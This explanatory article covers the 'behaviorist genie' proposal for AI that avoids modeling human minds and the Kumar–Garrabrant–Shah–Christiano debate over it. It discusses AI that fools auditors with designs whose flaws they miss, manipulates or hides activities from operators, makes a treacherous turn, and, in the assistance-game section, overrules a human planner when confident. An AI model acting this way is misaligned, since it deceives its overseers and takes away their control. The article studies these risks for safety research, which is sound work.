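# Behaviorist genies: AI that carries out instructions without modeling human minds

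## What a behaviorist genie is

A behaviorist genie is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that carries out tasks for people but is designed not to model minds in any detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea in the mid-2010s in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The proposal responds to a worry that a powerful AI that understands human psychology well could deceive or manipulate the people it works for. An AI that is excellent at engineering but poor at psychology might be safer and still do valuable work.

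Suppose a city orders a mass transit system from such an AI. The AI would have detailed models of track gradients, braking distances, electricity supply and construction costs. It would treat passengers roughly as an engineer treats water in a pipe, tracking how many enter and leave each station per hour. It would not model why a commuter prefers a seat to a shorter trip, or which arguments would persuade the city's transport committee. An order for a heat-resistant alloy would suit the AI better, because the materials and equipment involved can be modeled without psychology. The transit example comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post in which Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on AI that does not model people. Even they concede that a system for human passengers is hard to specify without some model of humans. Supporters and critics of the behaviorist genie disagree about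 how much an AI needs to know about minds to follow instructions usefully.

### Genies and behaviorists

The word "genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of advanced AI systems. A genie carries out people's orders, whereas a "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that each order must be limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad competence.) Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A genie should paint the cars and then stop. It should not paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper, or leave behind self-replicating machines that keep working after the last car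 is done.

Limited orders have some advantages for safety. The AI can ask its user questions before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the task demands. A safe cure for cancer is hard to describe, but it may be easier to describe than everything that people value. Arbital claims only a modest gain over building a sovereign, saying the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". However, a genie's users have unusual power, and a temptation to abuse it, for as long as they use the genie.

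A genie asks its user for orders. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the value of this in a discussion on Arbital. He described a "pseudo-genie" that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what the user would have said. If the predictions are accurate, he argued, the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only where the genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this claim, but he doubted that most genies worth building could predict their users reliably at the most critical moments. Christiano also held that an AI could not carry out instructions unless it could predict its user about that well. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought a cautious genie could make a burrito on request even if it could not predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

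The "behaviorist" half of the name comes from psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, behaviorism aims to promote the scientific study of behavior, and B. F. Skinner (1904–90) developed a radical version of it. In the school's heyday, scientists who discussed the inner details of a mind risked their standing. Arbital uses behaviorism as a metaphor for an AI that can model humans only through a restricted class of models. That class might include behavior rules, which are learned regularities that link a situation to an action without attributing a mental state. One such rule would be "When a train is ten minutes late, a fifth of the waiting passengers leave the platform" (the figure is invented), which doesn't mention annoyance or a plan to take a taxi.

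Yudkowsky did not admire behaviorism as a school of psychology. According to a summary of his 2008 post *The Comedy of Behaviorism*, empathy correctly predicts many kinds of behavior that conditioning cannot explain. The metaphor therefore implies that an AI that has only behavior rules should predict people worse than an AI that models their minds, and a behaviorist genie has this weakness by design. In earlier drafts, Yudkowsky first called the design a "Butlerian genie", after the ban in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* on machines in the likeness of a human mind, and then a "mindblind genie".

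### Models, optimizers and training

Here, a model is anything inside a system that represents something else and helps the system predict it. A route planner's table of travel times is a model of a road network. Programmers can write a model by hand, or training can produce one. A neural network is a program controlled by a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody labels what each number stands for. A human model is anything inside an AI, designed or trained, that represents what people prefer, believe, think or will do. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that, given a description of an outcome, accurately predicts whether people would approve of it.

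Human models matter for safety largely because an optimizer can use them to score well in ways people didn't intend. An optimizer is any process that searches for or selects whatever scores highest on a measure, regardless of why people chose that measure. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with strawberries. One user shows the AI's camera strawberries and other objects, and a second user in a control room presses a button to mark the strawberries. Later the AI selects objects itself, and the second user keeps giving feedback with the button. Everything in the training fits the goal "strawberries", but it fits the goal "events that make the second user press the button" equally well. An AI with the button press as its goal could analyze the second user's psychology and find ways to get a press without a strawberry. A behaviorist genie might end up with the same faulty goal, but it would lack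 the detailed model of the user that this kind of search relies on.

AI systems can acquire human models without anyone setting out to build them. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and what a person writes next depends on what that person knows and wants, so knowledge of people improves the predictions. Developers usually then train the network on feedback. People rate or compare its answers, and training shifts it toward answers that earn high ratings. Developers often train a separate network to predict the ratings and stand in for the raters, and that network is a human model by design.

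*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues for starting from the user's mind, because the objective of many tasks is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. People want an AI to find moves like Move 37 of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favor. They do not want it to win by exploiting a bug in a simulator. Both are surprising ways to score highly, and an agent needs to understand its user's intentions to tell them apart. A behaviorist genie would need some other way to distinguish them, such as a tighter specification of the task or a check with the user before it acts.

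### How much modeling

Human modeling is a matter of degree. In a conversation transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans. A program that learns Go by playing against itself would sit near the bottom, and a system for sales or marketing near the top. Shah's main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task and less on the source of its training feedback.

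Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. People can judge an AI's result alone, such as whether an alloy survives a given temperature, or they can also judge how the AI reached it. Judgments of the second kind, called process-level feedback, reveal more about the people who make them. Shah guessed that process-level feedback would multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made that number up. In sales or marketing it might add 1 percent, since the task already requires so much knowledge of people.

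Garrabrant framed the matter in terms of mutual information, a quantity from information theory. For two variables X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If X is what people do and Y is the internal state of an AI, a value of zero means that the AI's internals reveal nothing about people. As a yardstick for behaviorist genies the quantity is too blunt, because it does not separate knowledge of behavior from knowledge of minds. A table of hourly passenger counts shares information with people, and a behaviorist genie could well be free to use it.

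Avoiding human modeling completely is hard. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who designed them. They still advise designers to treat the choice as almost binary, and to model humans either very well or not at all. Yudkowsky's proposal does not fit that advice neatly, since it permits some models of people and forbids the rest.

### The Arbital proposal

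In Arbital's definition, a behaviorist genie is an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". The whitelist is the approved model class, the set of simple models of people that the AI may use. Yudkowsky's earlier drafts had a cap on detail instead. A cap requires some way to measure detail, while a whitelist requires someone to judge particular kinds of model safe. The restriction covers the minds of other AIs as well as human minds, and possibly the AI's own. It has five aims:

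- The AI should avoid mind crime when it models humans. Mind crime is Bostrom's term for moral harm to beings that exist inside a computation, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be such a being.
- The AI should not model distant superintelligences or alien civilizations. If it considered a hostile superintelligence in enough detail, Arbital warns, it might come to contain a model of one.
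- The AI should not manipulate its programmers, that is, change what they believe, want or do by routes they would not endorse.
- The AI should avoid mind crime in its internal processes. The most efficient program for a routine job, such as allocating memory on a cluster of computers, might turn out to be a complete agent with a model of itself.
- Self-improvement should become less accessible. An AI that understands little about minds, its own included, lacks some of the knowledge it would need to redesign itself.

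These aims overlap, but a design can meet one without meeting another. For example, a ban on modeling humans would not prevent some other part of the system, such as a memory allocator, from being conscious.

Yudkowsky sketches two kinds of design. One is a cleanly built AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a modeling problem is about to become a mind-modeling problem and routes it to the approved model class. Suppose an AI of this kind is planning train routes and needs to predict whether commuters would tolerate changing trains at a certain station. It would apply an approved rule, perhaps a fixed penalty in minutes for every change, instead of working out how commuters feel.

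This routing design might need several components that nobody has built. One is a nonperson predicate, a test that never clears a program that is a person. It would have to screen every hypothesis the AI might consider, resist loopholes and still clear enough harmless computations for the AI to work. A similar test would have to screen the AI's own subprograms and self-modifications. The AI would also need a reliable way to recognize each attempt to model a human or anything that humans partly affect, which is difficult because people affect traffic, prices and the flow of dammed rivers. Yudkowsky allows a possible exception for the programmers, in which the AI would model some of their intentions in more detail, but not enough to manipulate them psychologically. Distant alien civilizations are easier to exclude, because none are visible and leaving them out should not distort the rest of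 the AI's picture of the world.

The restrictions would also have to be reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to change itself would keep them. Such a restriction is called an epistemic exclusion. Arbital illustrates it with the problem of building an AI that never knows, or wants to know, what is in someone's basement, no matter what else it learns.

In the alternative design, which has no general detector, the builders would use algorithms they understand, rule out self-improvement, and shape the system so that it never gains much capability to model humans or distant superintelligences. Every part of the system would already work within a known class of models, so the builders would then have to stop human models from appearing elsewhere, for instance in a subagent the AI creates. If human monitors had to approve each new subject before it joined a whitelist, they could decline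 to approve programmer manipulation. That works only while nothing evades the whitelist, even by accident, and the supervision could become unmanageable. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that tries to open a new human-modeling domain once per second, which would give its monitors 86,400 decisions a day.

He does not claim that either design would solve the safety problem. Most of the theory of safe genies would still be necessary, as would most of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He also calls the restriction "very severe". It rules out several obvious ways of conveying to an AI what people want, even for a single command. Other genies might be easier to build, and there may be no class of models that is both useful and safe. The idea appeals to him because few other restrictions make an AI safer without making it too weak to matter. For example,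 an AI that understands the physical world very well might still invent and deploy nanotechnology.

In a comment on the entry, Christiano wrote that the concept seemed too improbable to deserve much attention while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if people gave up so much efficacy for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that is nearly under control and becomes dangerous only when it starts to think about people, since that would suggest something deeply wrong with the system. His point about efficacy is weaker for work on alloys than for work on transit systems, but his second point applies to both because it concerns whether the restriction would make the control problem much easier.

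### From 2008 to 2021

The ideas behind the proposal go back to 2008, when Yudkowsky published *The Comedy of Behaviorism* and *Nonperson Predicates*. By December 2015 he and Christiano were arguing on Arbital about genies that predict their orders, and his list of open subproblems followed in March 2016. The behaviorist genie entry dates from the same period. The reward-modeling paper appeared in 2018. A year later Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at MIRI, argued for AI without human models. Garrabrant and Shah debated the question in public in February 2021, and Bensinger published the transcript that August. Much of the debate was about STEM AI, a proposed AI that would learn only science, engineering and mathematics. The leading AI systems of 2026 take the opposite approach, since developers train them on human text.

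## The case for AI that does not model people

MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) described Kumar and Garrabrant's post as a call for safety researchers to begin prioritizing "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". The post itself is more cautious, since Kumar and Garrabrant wanted such work to go on alongside research that relies on human models and did not consider their arguments decisive.

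The argument starts from the difference between people's actual preferences and the evidence an AI can learn them from. People's actual preferences are what they would want on reflection, and they may not fully know them. An AI has to learn from something easier to observe, such as whether a person approves of a plan after an hour's reading. If a strong optimizer then searches for plans that win approval, it can find plans that people approve of but would not want on reflection. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target.

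### Independent audits

Suppose a city's engineers have an AGI that they believe is safe, though they aren't certain, and they want it to design the mass transit system. They first test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, on data from an invented city. Then they try stranger invented cities to see whether it still works when conditions change. Each time, the AI produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and figures. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, whether the engineers should now run the AI on the real city's data and build the result depends partly on whether the AI models people.

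An AI without a human model has to rely on its knowledge of transit to produce a convincing design. An AI that also knows how engineers judge designs can instead look for one whose faults they will miss. If bad designs that look good are easier to find than good designs, an AI searching for a design that engineers will approve will tend to find a bad one.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose two AIs each produce 1,000 candidate designs, 100 of which are good. In both cases, 90% of the good designs look good to the engineers. Of the bad designs, 5% look good if the AI has no model of humans, compared with 60% if it has one.

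| | No human model | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that look good | 90 | 90 |
| Bad designs that look good | 45 | 540 |
| Share of good-looking designs that are good | 67% | 14% |

The last row follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) / P(looks good)

The probability that an approved design is good is 0.09 / 0.135, or about 67%, for the AI without a human model, and 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%, for the other AI. The engineers are equally careful in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second, because a good design is only 1.5 times as likely as a bad one to pass inspection, compared with 18 times in the first.

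The example assumes that both AIs produce good designs equally often, which may be unfair to the AI with the human model, since an AI that understands passengers might well design better systems for them. However, about 57% of its designs would have to be good before inspection for the engineers' approval to justify the same 67% confidence. Shah replied more generally in comments on the post. He agreed that audits that are less independent add some risk, but thought this mattered far less than building the AI well in the first place.

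Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to teaching to the test. A test score reflects a student's knowledge fairly well if the student prepared by studying the material. If the student studied past tests instead, the score reflects skill at passing tests, and the higher it is, the less it indicates about how well the student knows the material. The past tests correspond to the human model and the material to people's actual preferences.

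People do not want to be fooled, and an AI with a good human model might learn this. But the engineers would then be relying on the AI to have learned the preference correctly and to act on it, and the purpose of the audit was to avoid that reliance.

Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose the engineers find a flaw in a design, reject it, debug the AI and run it again. They will stop when a design passes, either because it is good or because they missed its flaws. Repeated rounds therefore select for designs that fool the engineers, even if nothing inside the AI represents an engineer. With the numbers above, an AI that produces only bad designs would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the engineers in ten independent rounds. Kumar and Garrabrant call this pressure "outer-loop" optimization and consider it weaker than a search inside the AI.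 Engineers might debug a system a few dozen times, whereas an AI with a human model could test thousands of designs against that model before showing any to a person.

The audit argument applies most directly to models of the auditors. A rule such as "The engineers approve any plan with a long appendix" would help an AI a great deal in deceiving engineers, while hourly passenger counts would help little. A behaviorist genie's approved model class would therefore have to exclude some very simple rules.

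Engineers can also change the audit itself to make it more independent, for example by simulating the proposed network and measuring its travel times and delays, which do not depend on how persuasive the design is. This works better for transit than for tasks whose success is harder to measure.

### Bugs

Even a sound theory of safe AI would not help if programmers implemented it incorrectly. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine all the possible versions of a system, arranged by how closely they resemble the intended design. Because of bugs and misunderstandings, the first AGI may turn out to be a near neighbor of that design, so its builders would want all the near neighbors to be safe too. A bug changes how an AI's knowledge affects its behavior. If the AI knows a lot about human preferences, some of the neighboring designs will use that knowledge badly.

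Their simplest example is a flipped sign. Suppose programmers want an AI to do a limited task but mistakenly build one that pursues a goal without limit. If the goal is to solve puzzles and a plus sign becomes a minus sign, the AI will look for wrong answers. If the goal is to satisfy human preferences, the same error makes it look for whatever people least want.

OpenAI researchers ran into a small version of this bug later in 2019. They were training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, with a penalty that kept its output close to natural language. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But it also flipped the penalty's sign, so the text stayed fluent while the training pushed it toward low ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The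 researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it finished.

The model in this case was weak, and its makers could correct the code. Shah doubted that the flipped sign was a good guide to advanced AI. He did not expect anyone to build a general-purpose optimizer and then insert a mathematical goal that nobody could correct. A sign error does much less harm if developers can still correct the system after they see what it does.

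The argument from bugs is about how bad the worst outcomes are. A puzzle solver could still cause a catastrophe, for instance by seizing resources that people need and using them to solve more puzzles. It might kill people as a side effect, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and miserable. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, whatever the overall risk of catastrophe from bugs, because those outcomes depend on information about people. They add that an AI with accurately encoded values gives hostile actors something to threaten, and that human models may raise the risk of mind crime and of unexpected agents inside the system.

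### From modeling to manipulation

A bug could also do harm by leading an AI to manipulate people. The AI might try to break into systems that people believe are secure, or hide its activities from its operators. A good psychological model would help it predict which loopholes people would overlook and how they would react to its actions. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore describe human modeling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses the model to manipulate them.

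By 2021, Garrabrant thought the strongest reason to avoid human models was that an overseer who examines a system's internal workings might not be able to tell modeling from manipulation. In the conversation that Bensinger published, he said that the 2019 post had left this reason out. He still believed that a system that models people could easily start to manipulate them, but this was no longer his main concern.

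An AI that writes a report on a transit plan for a city's transport committee might predict what the members already know, compare how they would respond to two drafts, and choose one. It might do this whether it is trying to write a clear report or a manipulative one. The difference is whether it chooses the draft that helps the members understand the plan or the draft that gets their votes, and that could be a small detail in a very large computation. An AI that designs alloys doesn't need to make any predictions about the committee. If its overseers found one inside it, they would have a reason to stop it without first working out what the prediction was for.

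Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight in general. He thought that with 20 years of real effort, researchers might learn to tell superintelligent thought about physics from thought about people, but he saw no hope of telling a system that is trying to manipulate a person from one that is legitimately following a method such as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, which Christiano proposed in 2016 and 2017, AI systems learn over many rounds from human experts assisted by AI.

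Garrabrant concluded that the AI should be barred from all human modeling, though he did not claim that all reasoning about people is dangerous. This rule would forbid a great deal of harmless thought, including the work that goes into an honest report. He argued that the rule does not need to separate good behavior from bad exactly, as long as it excludes the bad behavior and allows enough useful work.

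This rule is stricter than Yudkowsky's, which lets a behaviorist genie use approved models of people. The genie's overseers would have to distinguish those from forbidden ones. That might be easy if the approved model is a fixed penalty for changing trains, written in a known part of the program. It would be much harder if the AI had learned its model of passengers in a neural network, where nothing labels which parts forecast crowding and which represent what commuters think.

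Even Garrabrant's simpler line requires tools that do not exist. He used mutual information to illustrate the kind of check he had in mind but did not propose it as the actual test. He suggested that the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody had yet defined.

It is also unclear whether a ban on modeling humans should cover reasoning about agents in general. An audience member pointed out that an AI might attack whoever was running it if it knew only that they were some kind of agent, not that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about humans, but still frightening. He was unsure whether an AI could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents. If not, he said, many plans would be in serious trouble. Shah agreed that anyone who bans modeling humans should probably ban reasoning about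 agents too.

Shah also agreed that oversight is harder when a system's legitimate work resembles manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that oversight could succeed. He hoped developers could combine training a system against inputs that tend to provoke bad behavior, looking for signs of deception among the concepts in its network, and checking what it would have done in other circumstances. If these methods work well enough, overseers could let an AI model people and still catch manipulation. Garrabrant's argument depends on the methods failing when an AI models people.

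### Three claims and their odds

Garrabrant's broader case for this kind of AI, as he put it in the conversation that Bensinger published, combines three claims:

- People may be able to build an AGI that solves problems in fields such as physics without modeling humans.
- This may be safer than building one that relies on human models.
- An AI that can solve only such problems may be enough to "save the world", in the sense of getting humanity past the dangers of advanced AI.

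Garrabrant gave a "moderate probability" to the claim that AI without human models is significantly easier to align, meaning to make safe and faithful to people's intentions. He gave only a "small but non-negligible" probability to the claim that such AI could save the world. He offered no figures. The full case needs all three claims to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. For example, if each had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight. Garrabrant still thought the combination was probable enough to deserve a lot of attention.

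To illustrate the third claim, that technical knowledge alone might open up safer options, Garrabrant offered a plan that he himself called silly. An AI that knows only science and engineering would help to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a way to scan human brains. People would then use the computer to run a vast organization of scanned humans, who would work out what to do next. He did not expect anyone to follow this plan. The example also shows that the case leaves much to people, who would still have to decide what to do with the technology.

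Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each of the three claims. He accepted that some scientific AI can do without human models, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he would have bet against the same approach for scientific reasoning in general. He guessed that a complete plan based on IDA was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one based on AI without human models.

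The two men also disagreed about how dangerous the default course of AI development is. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. That estimate assumed no further help from longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, and he made it before taking other researchers' opinions into account. He therefore preferred a plan that would probably work and might halve the remaining risk. Garrabrant did not think any plan he knew of was likely to work, so he was more drawn to an unexplored option.

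He also thought that safety researchers were neglecting this option. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant found that nearly all the safety research with a concrete design and a next step to try relied on human models. Their examples included IDA; debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge; and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI starts out unsure of its goal and learns it from a person. They thought some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the person who gives feedback. Work that did not rely on human models included methods for containing an AI, interrupting it safely and limiting its side effects. Neglect strengthens the case for some research on AI without human models, since the first few projects in a neglected field may teach a lot, but it does not make the approach more likely to succeed.

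### Two kinds of risk

An AI that gets no human guidance about how to reason has to find its own methods. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolution, a long search through possible methods that keeps whichever ones solve the problems. The search covers many more possibilities than it would if people taught the AI their own methods. The resulting AI may reason in alien ways that people struggle to understand, and it may pursue goals that nobody chose.

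Human guidance brings a different risk. Process-level feedback contains information about people, and the AI is likely to absorb it. Its overseers can then no longer use the simple rule that any thought about people is a warning sign.

Garrabrant first suggested that the guided approach might be riskier. Shah then said that in the unguided approach nobody gives the AI feedback on its process, "so its process could be wild". Garrabrant replied that, described that way, the unguided approach might obviously be riskier, and that he did not know. He settled on a weaker claim, that the two risks differ in kind and researchers should try to reduce both. He thought the approach without human models also looked bad, but that its risks were more uncertain and might be lower.

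Shah thought that whether an AI is safer without knowledge of people depends on how capable it is. To turn on its operators successfully, an AI must usually predict how they will respond. One that is somewhat smarter than a human but knows almost nothing about people would struggle to predict this, so Shah mostly accepted that it would be safer. He was far more afraid of the same design at much higher levels of intelligence. A system with goals of its own might seek more resources and study the world to get them. It would then discover people, learn about them very quickly, and act against them. An AI trained under human guidance might by then have learned to share its operators' goals, but one kept ignorant of people would have had no chance to.

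Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such AI forever. He said that human values have to be taken into account at some point, and that AI without human models only postpones that problem. Shah had no objection to postponing it.

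## The case that safe and useful AI must model people

In 2019 comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, Shah argued that an AI needs a lot of information about what people want before it can do what they want, and that an AI with this much information can model people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept the first claim. They write that human preferences are hard to specify, especially in complex domains, and that this is why so much safety research tries to learn them from what people say, do and approve of.

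### Counting the bits

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose the city's transit plan comes down to 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether trains run all night and whether children ride free. That gives 2²⁰ possible plans, or 1,048,576. If the city would be happy with 1,024 of them, the information needed to reach an acceptable plan is

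log₂(1,048,576 / 1,024) = 10 bits.

Ten well-chosen answers from the city would be enough. Without them, an AI that picked a plan at random would satisfy the city about once in a thousand tries. An AI that ran the whole construction project would make far more than 20 choices, and a much smaller share of its possible plans would be acceptable. If that share were one in 2³⁰⁰, somebody would have to supply 300 bits.

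The bits can come from the written order, from programmers who reject bad designs, or from people who rate the AI's work. If the bits end up inside the AI, it can use them to predict people. An AI that has learned the city's ten answers can also predict how the city would choose between two new plans that differ on those points, so it has a human model, because something inside it represents what people prefer. Shah made a milder version of this point in his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, saying that if "incentive" is defined very broadly, an AI always has an incentive to model humans, because it needs some information about their preferences to do anything they like.

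The argument shows that a useful AI needs some information about people, but not that it needs detailed knowledge of their psychology. The city's answers about night trains and fares would not help an AI guess which flaws its engineers will overlook. An order for an alloy requires even less information, perhaps a temperature, a strength and a price.

The hardest requirements to supply are the ones people leave out. Donald Hobson, an audience member in 2021, gave the example of a request to put two strawberries on a plate. The person asking also wants the world to survive, but wouldn't think to mention it. A behaviorist genie's programmers would have to find these requirements and write them down, or express them through an approved model. An AI with a good model of humans might infer them.

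Collecting information about people is also not enough to make an AI safe. A camera above a busy street would record a huge amount of it, but developers would still need a way to turn that information into limits on the AI's behavior.

Garrabrant never fully answered the information argument in the conversation. By then his main reason for avoiding human models had shifted to oversight, so he and Shah barely discussed the 2019 comments, which Shah said he stood by. Garrabrant did say he was not too worried about information that enters a system because its designers took inspiration from how people think.

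### The cost in usefulness

Christiano's first objection to the behaviorist genie, in his comment on Arbital, was that people would not give up so much usefulness for safety. He said they would do so only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI failed and either the world became very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group took it over. Coordination matters because a developer that restricts its AI can fall behind competitors that don't.

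Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar problem in the audience discussion in 2021. It seemed to him that an AI that cannot interact with people would be uncompetitive and unable to solve the whole alignment problem. He asked for a plausible story in which such an AI would be enough. Garrabrant said he could not give a good one for physics as it exists today. Instead, he described an imaginary world in which reversing one particular hash, a function that is easy to compute but extremely hard to run backward, would unlock unlimited computing power. In that world, an AI that knew only computer science could change everything. Garrabrant concluded that whether technical skill is enough depends on facts about the world, and that nobody can rule it out by thinking about intelligence alone.

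Ben Pace, who was reading out the audience's questions, was more hopeful. He thought someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have turned them into a strategic advantage in several ways. Shah doubted this would be easy for anyone not already a major power. Joe Collman, another audience member, pointed out that whoever gained such an advantage would still have to make AI safe afterward. Shah would have bet against technical AI being enough, though he thought 99% confidence was probably too high.

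Garrabrant and Shah also discussed what developers would have done if nobody had worried about AI safety. Garrabrant suggested that they would have stayed closer to AI without human models, because the field was just trying to solve problems before safety researchers got involved. Shah thought they would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behavior. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. Human feedback is a convenient source of the bits that Shah's argument requires, and developers have an ordinary commercial reason to use it.

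Shah thought it was worth steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He also found it plausible that nobody should build AI for tasks that come close to manipulation. But he saw these as choices about what to use AI for, mostly separate from technical research on how to make it safe.

### Feedback on reasoning

Shah's case also rests on the value of process-level feedback, which reveals more about people than feedback on results does. People have to use their own judgment to decide whether a line of reasoning is careful, relevant or honest, whereas the result of a heat test on an alloy does not depend on who runs it. Shah said there seems to be no correct, human-independent standard for judging a process, so an AI that learns from these judgments will also learn about the judges.

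Garrabrant could imagine an exception. People might have a core of decision-making skill that is not specific to humans but that they cannot write down as code, and an AI could learn it from them without learning much about them. He thought the best version of IDA should work almost as well on a physics problem if well-intentioned aliens replaced its human experts. But he was not sure people have such a core. In IDA, people also oversee the AI, and he suspected their oversight would carry rich information about them even when the task did not. Hobson added that people reveal things about themselves even while solving equations. Garrabrant agreed this could happen, but hoped a system could watch for it well enough to achieve something great first.

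Developers could avoid the problem by judging results alone. Shah pointed out that IDA and debate can both work this way, with a program scoring the answers if possible. But he thought this would defeat the purpose of both methods, which is to let people examine how the AI reached an answer. He compared debate without feedback on the process to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both men expected that supporters of these methods would not be excited by such versions.

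By the end of the conversation Shah was "a little bit more interested" in AI without human models, since process-level feedback might introduce unnecessary risks, but he still would not have put resources into it. He suspected that good reasoning is inherently messy and that nobody can separate it sharply from what humans want. He expected an AI to pick up information about its overseers, but he thought oversight would be good enough to keep it from manipulating them. Garrabrant doubted that oversight would be good enough, because he thought overseers would struggle to tell modeling from manipulation.

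### What happens when the AI learns about people

Christiano's second objection was that if an AI is nearly under control but becomes dangerous when it thinks about people, something must be deeply wrong with it. He called this a "super scary bug" that would probably cause harm one way or another, and he assumed MIRI would agree.

Shah worried that a highly capable AI would discover people while seeking resources, which is one way the bug might cause harm. He feared a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against its operators once it can succeed. Keeping the AI ignorant of people would delay that turn without changing its goals.

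This objection is strongest against an AI that has open-ended goals and is free to learn about anything. Yudkowsky's genie is instead supposed to have limited tasks, which give it less reason to gather resources, and a restriction on modeling minds that survives any changes it makes to itself. But nobody has shown how to build such a restriction, so the objection applies to any genie whose restriction might fail.

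Restricting an AI from modeling people could still be useful as a backup, which engineers often install even when they believe the main system is sound. Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of people would make a somewhat superhuman AI safer, and he and Garrabrant agreed that nobody needs an AI as intelligent as physics allows. But the restriction would be a poor substitute for fixing the AI's goals, because it would weaken as the AI became more capable.

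### Learning the goal from a person

If an AI is going to learn about people anyway, its designers can make learning what they want part of its job. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of assistance game. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, describe an assistance game as one in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. They write the reward as

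R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ),

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the person's action and aᴬ is the assistant's action. The last term, θ, stands for what the person wants. The assistant starts with a range of possible values for θ and has to learn which is right from what the person does. Since both players gain when the assistant learns, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to pay attention.

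Uncertainty about θ also gives the assistant a reason to defer. Suppose a transit AI is considering whether to close a small station so that trains can run faster. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the city would gain 10 points of value from the closure and a 40% chance that it would lose 12. If it closes the station without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

If it asks a city planner who knows the right answer, the planner will allow the closure only when it is good for the city. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the AI should ask. More generally, if u is the value of an action and doing nothing is worth zero, then

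E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The left side is the value of letting a well-informed person decide, and the right side is the best the AI can do by itself. The same reasoning gives the AI a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence that its plan is bad.

The reason to defer weakens as the AI becomes more confident or the planner less reliable:

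| AI's confidence that the closure is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking a perfect planner | Planner's error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

An AI that is 95% confident should overrule a planner who is wrong one time in ten. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but dangerous if it has misunderstood what the city wants.

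The AI therefore needs to know how people make mistakes as well as what they want. A commuter who always takes the slow train might like the view or might have misread the timetable. Her behavior fits both explanations, so the designers have to build in some assumption about how people make mistakes. An inaccurate assumption could lead the AI to learn the wrong goal from her and become confident in it. But an accurate one gives the AI the sort of knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant feared an AI would use to fool its auditors.

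Shah supported assistance games only for fairly limited tasks, which might involve nothing but physics. He disliked the idea of an AI that uses an assistance game to learn all human values and then optimizes the universe, and as far as he knew, so did Russell.

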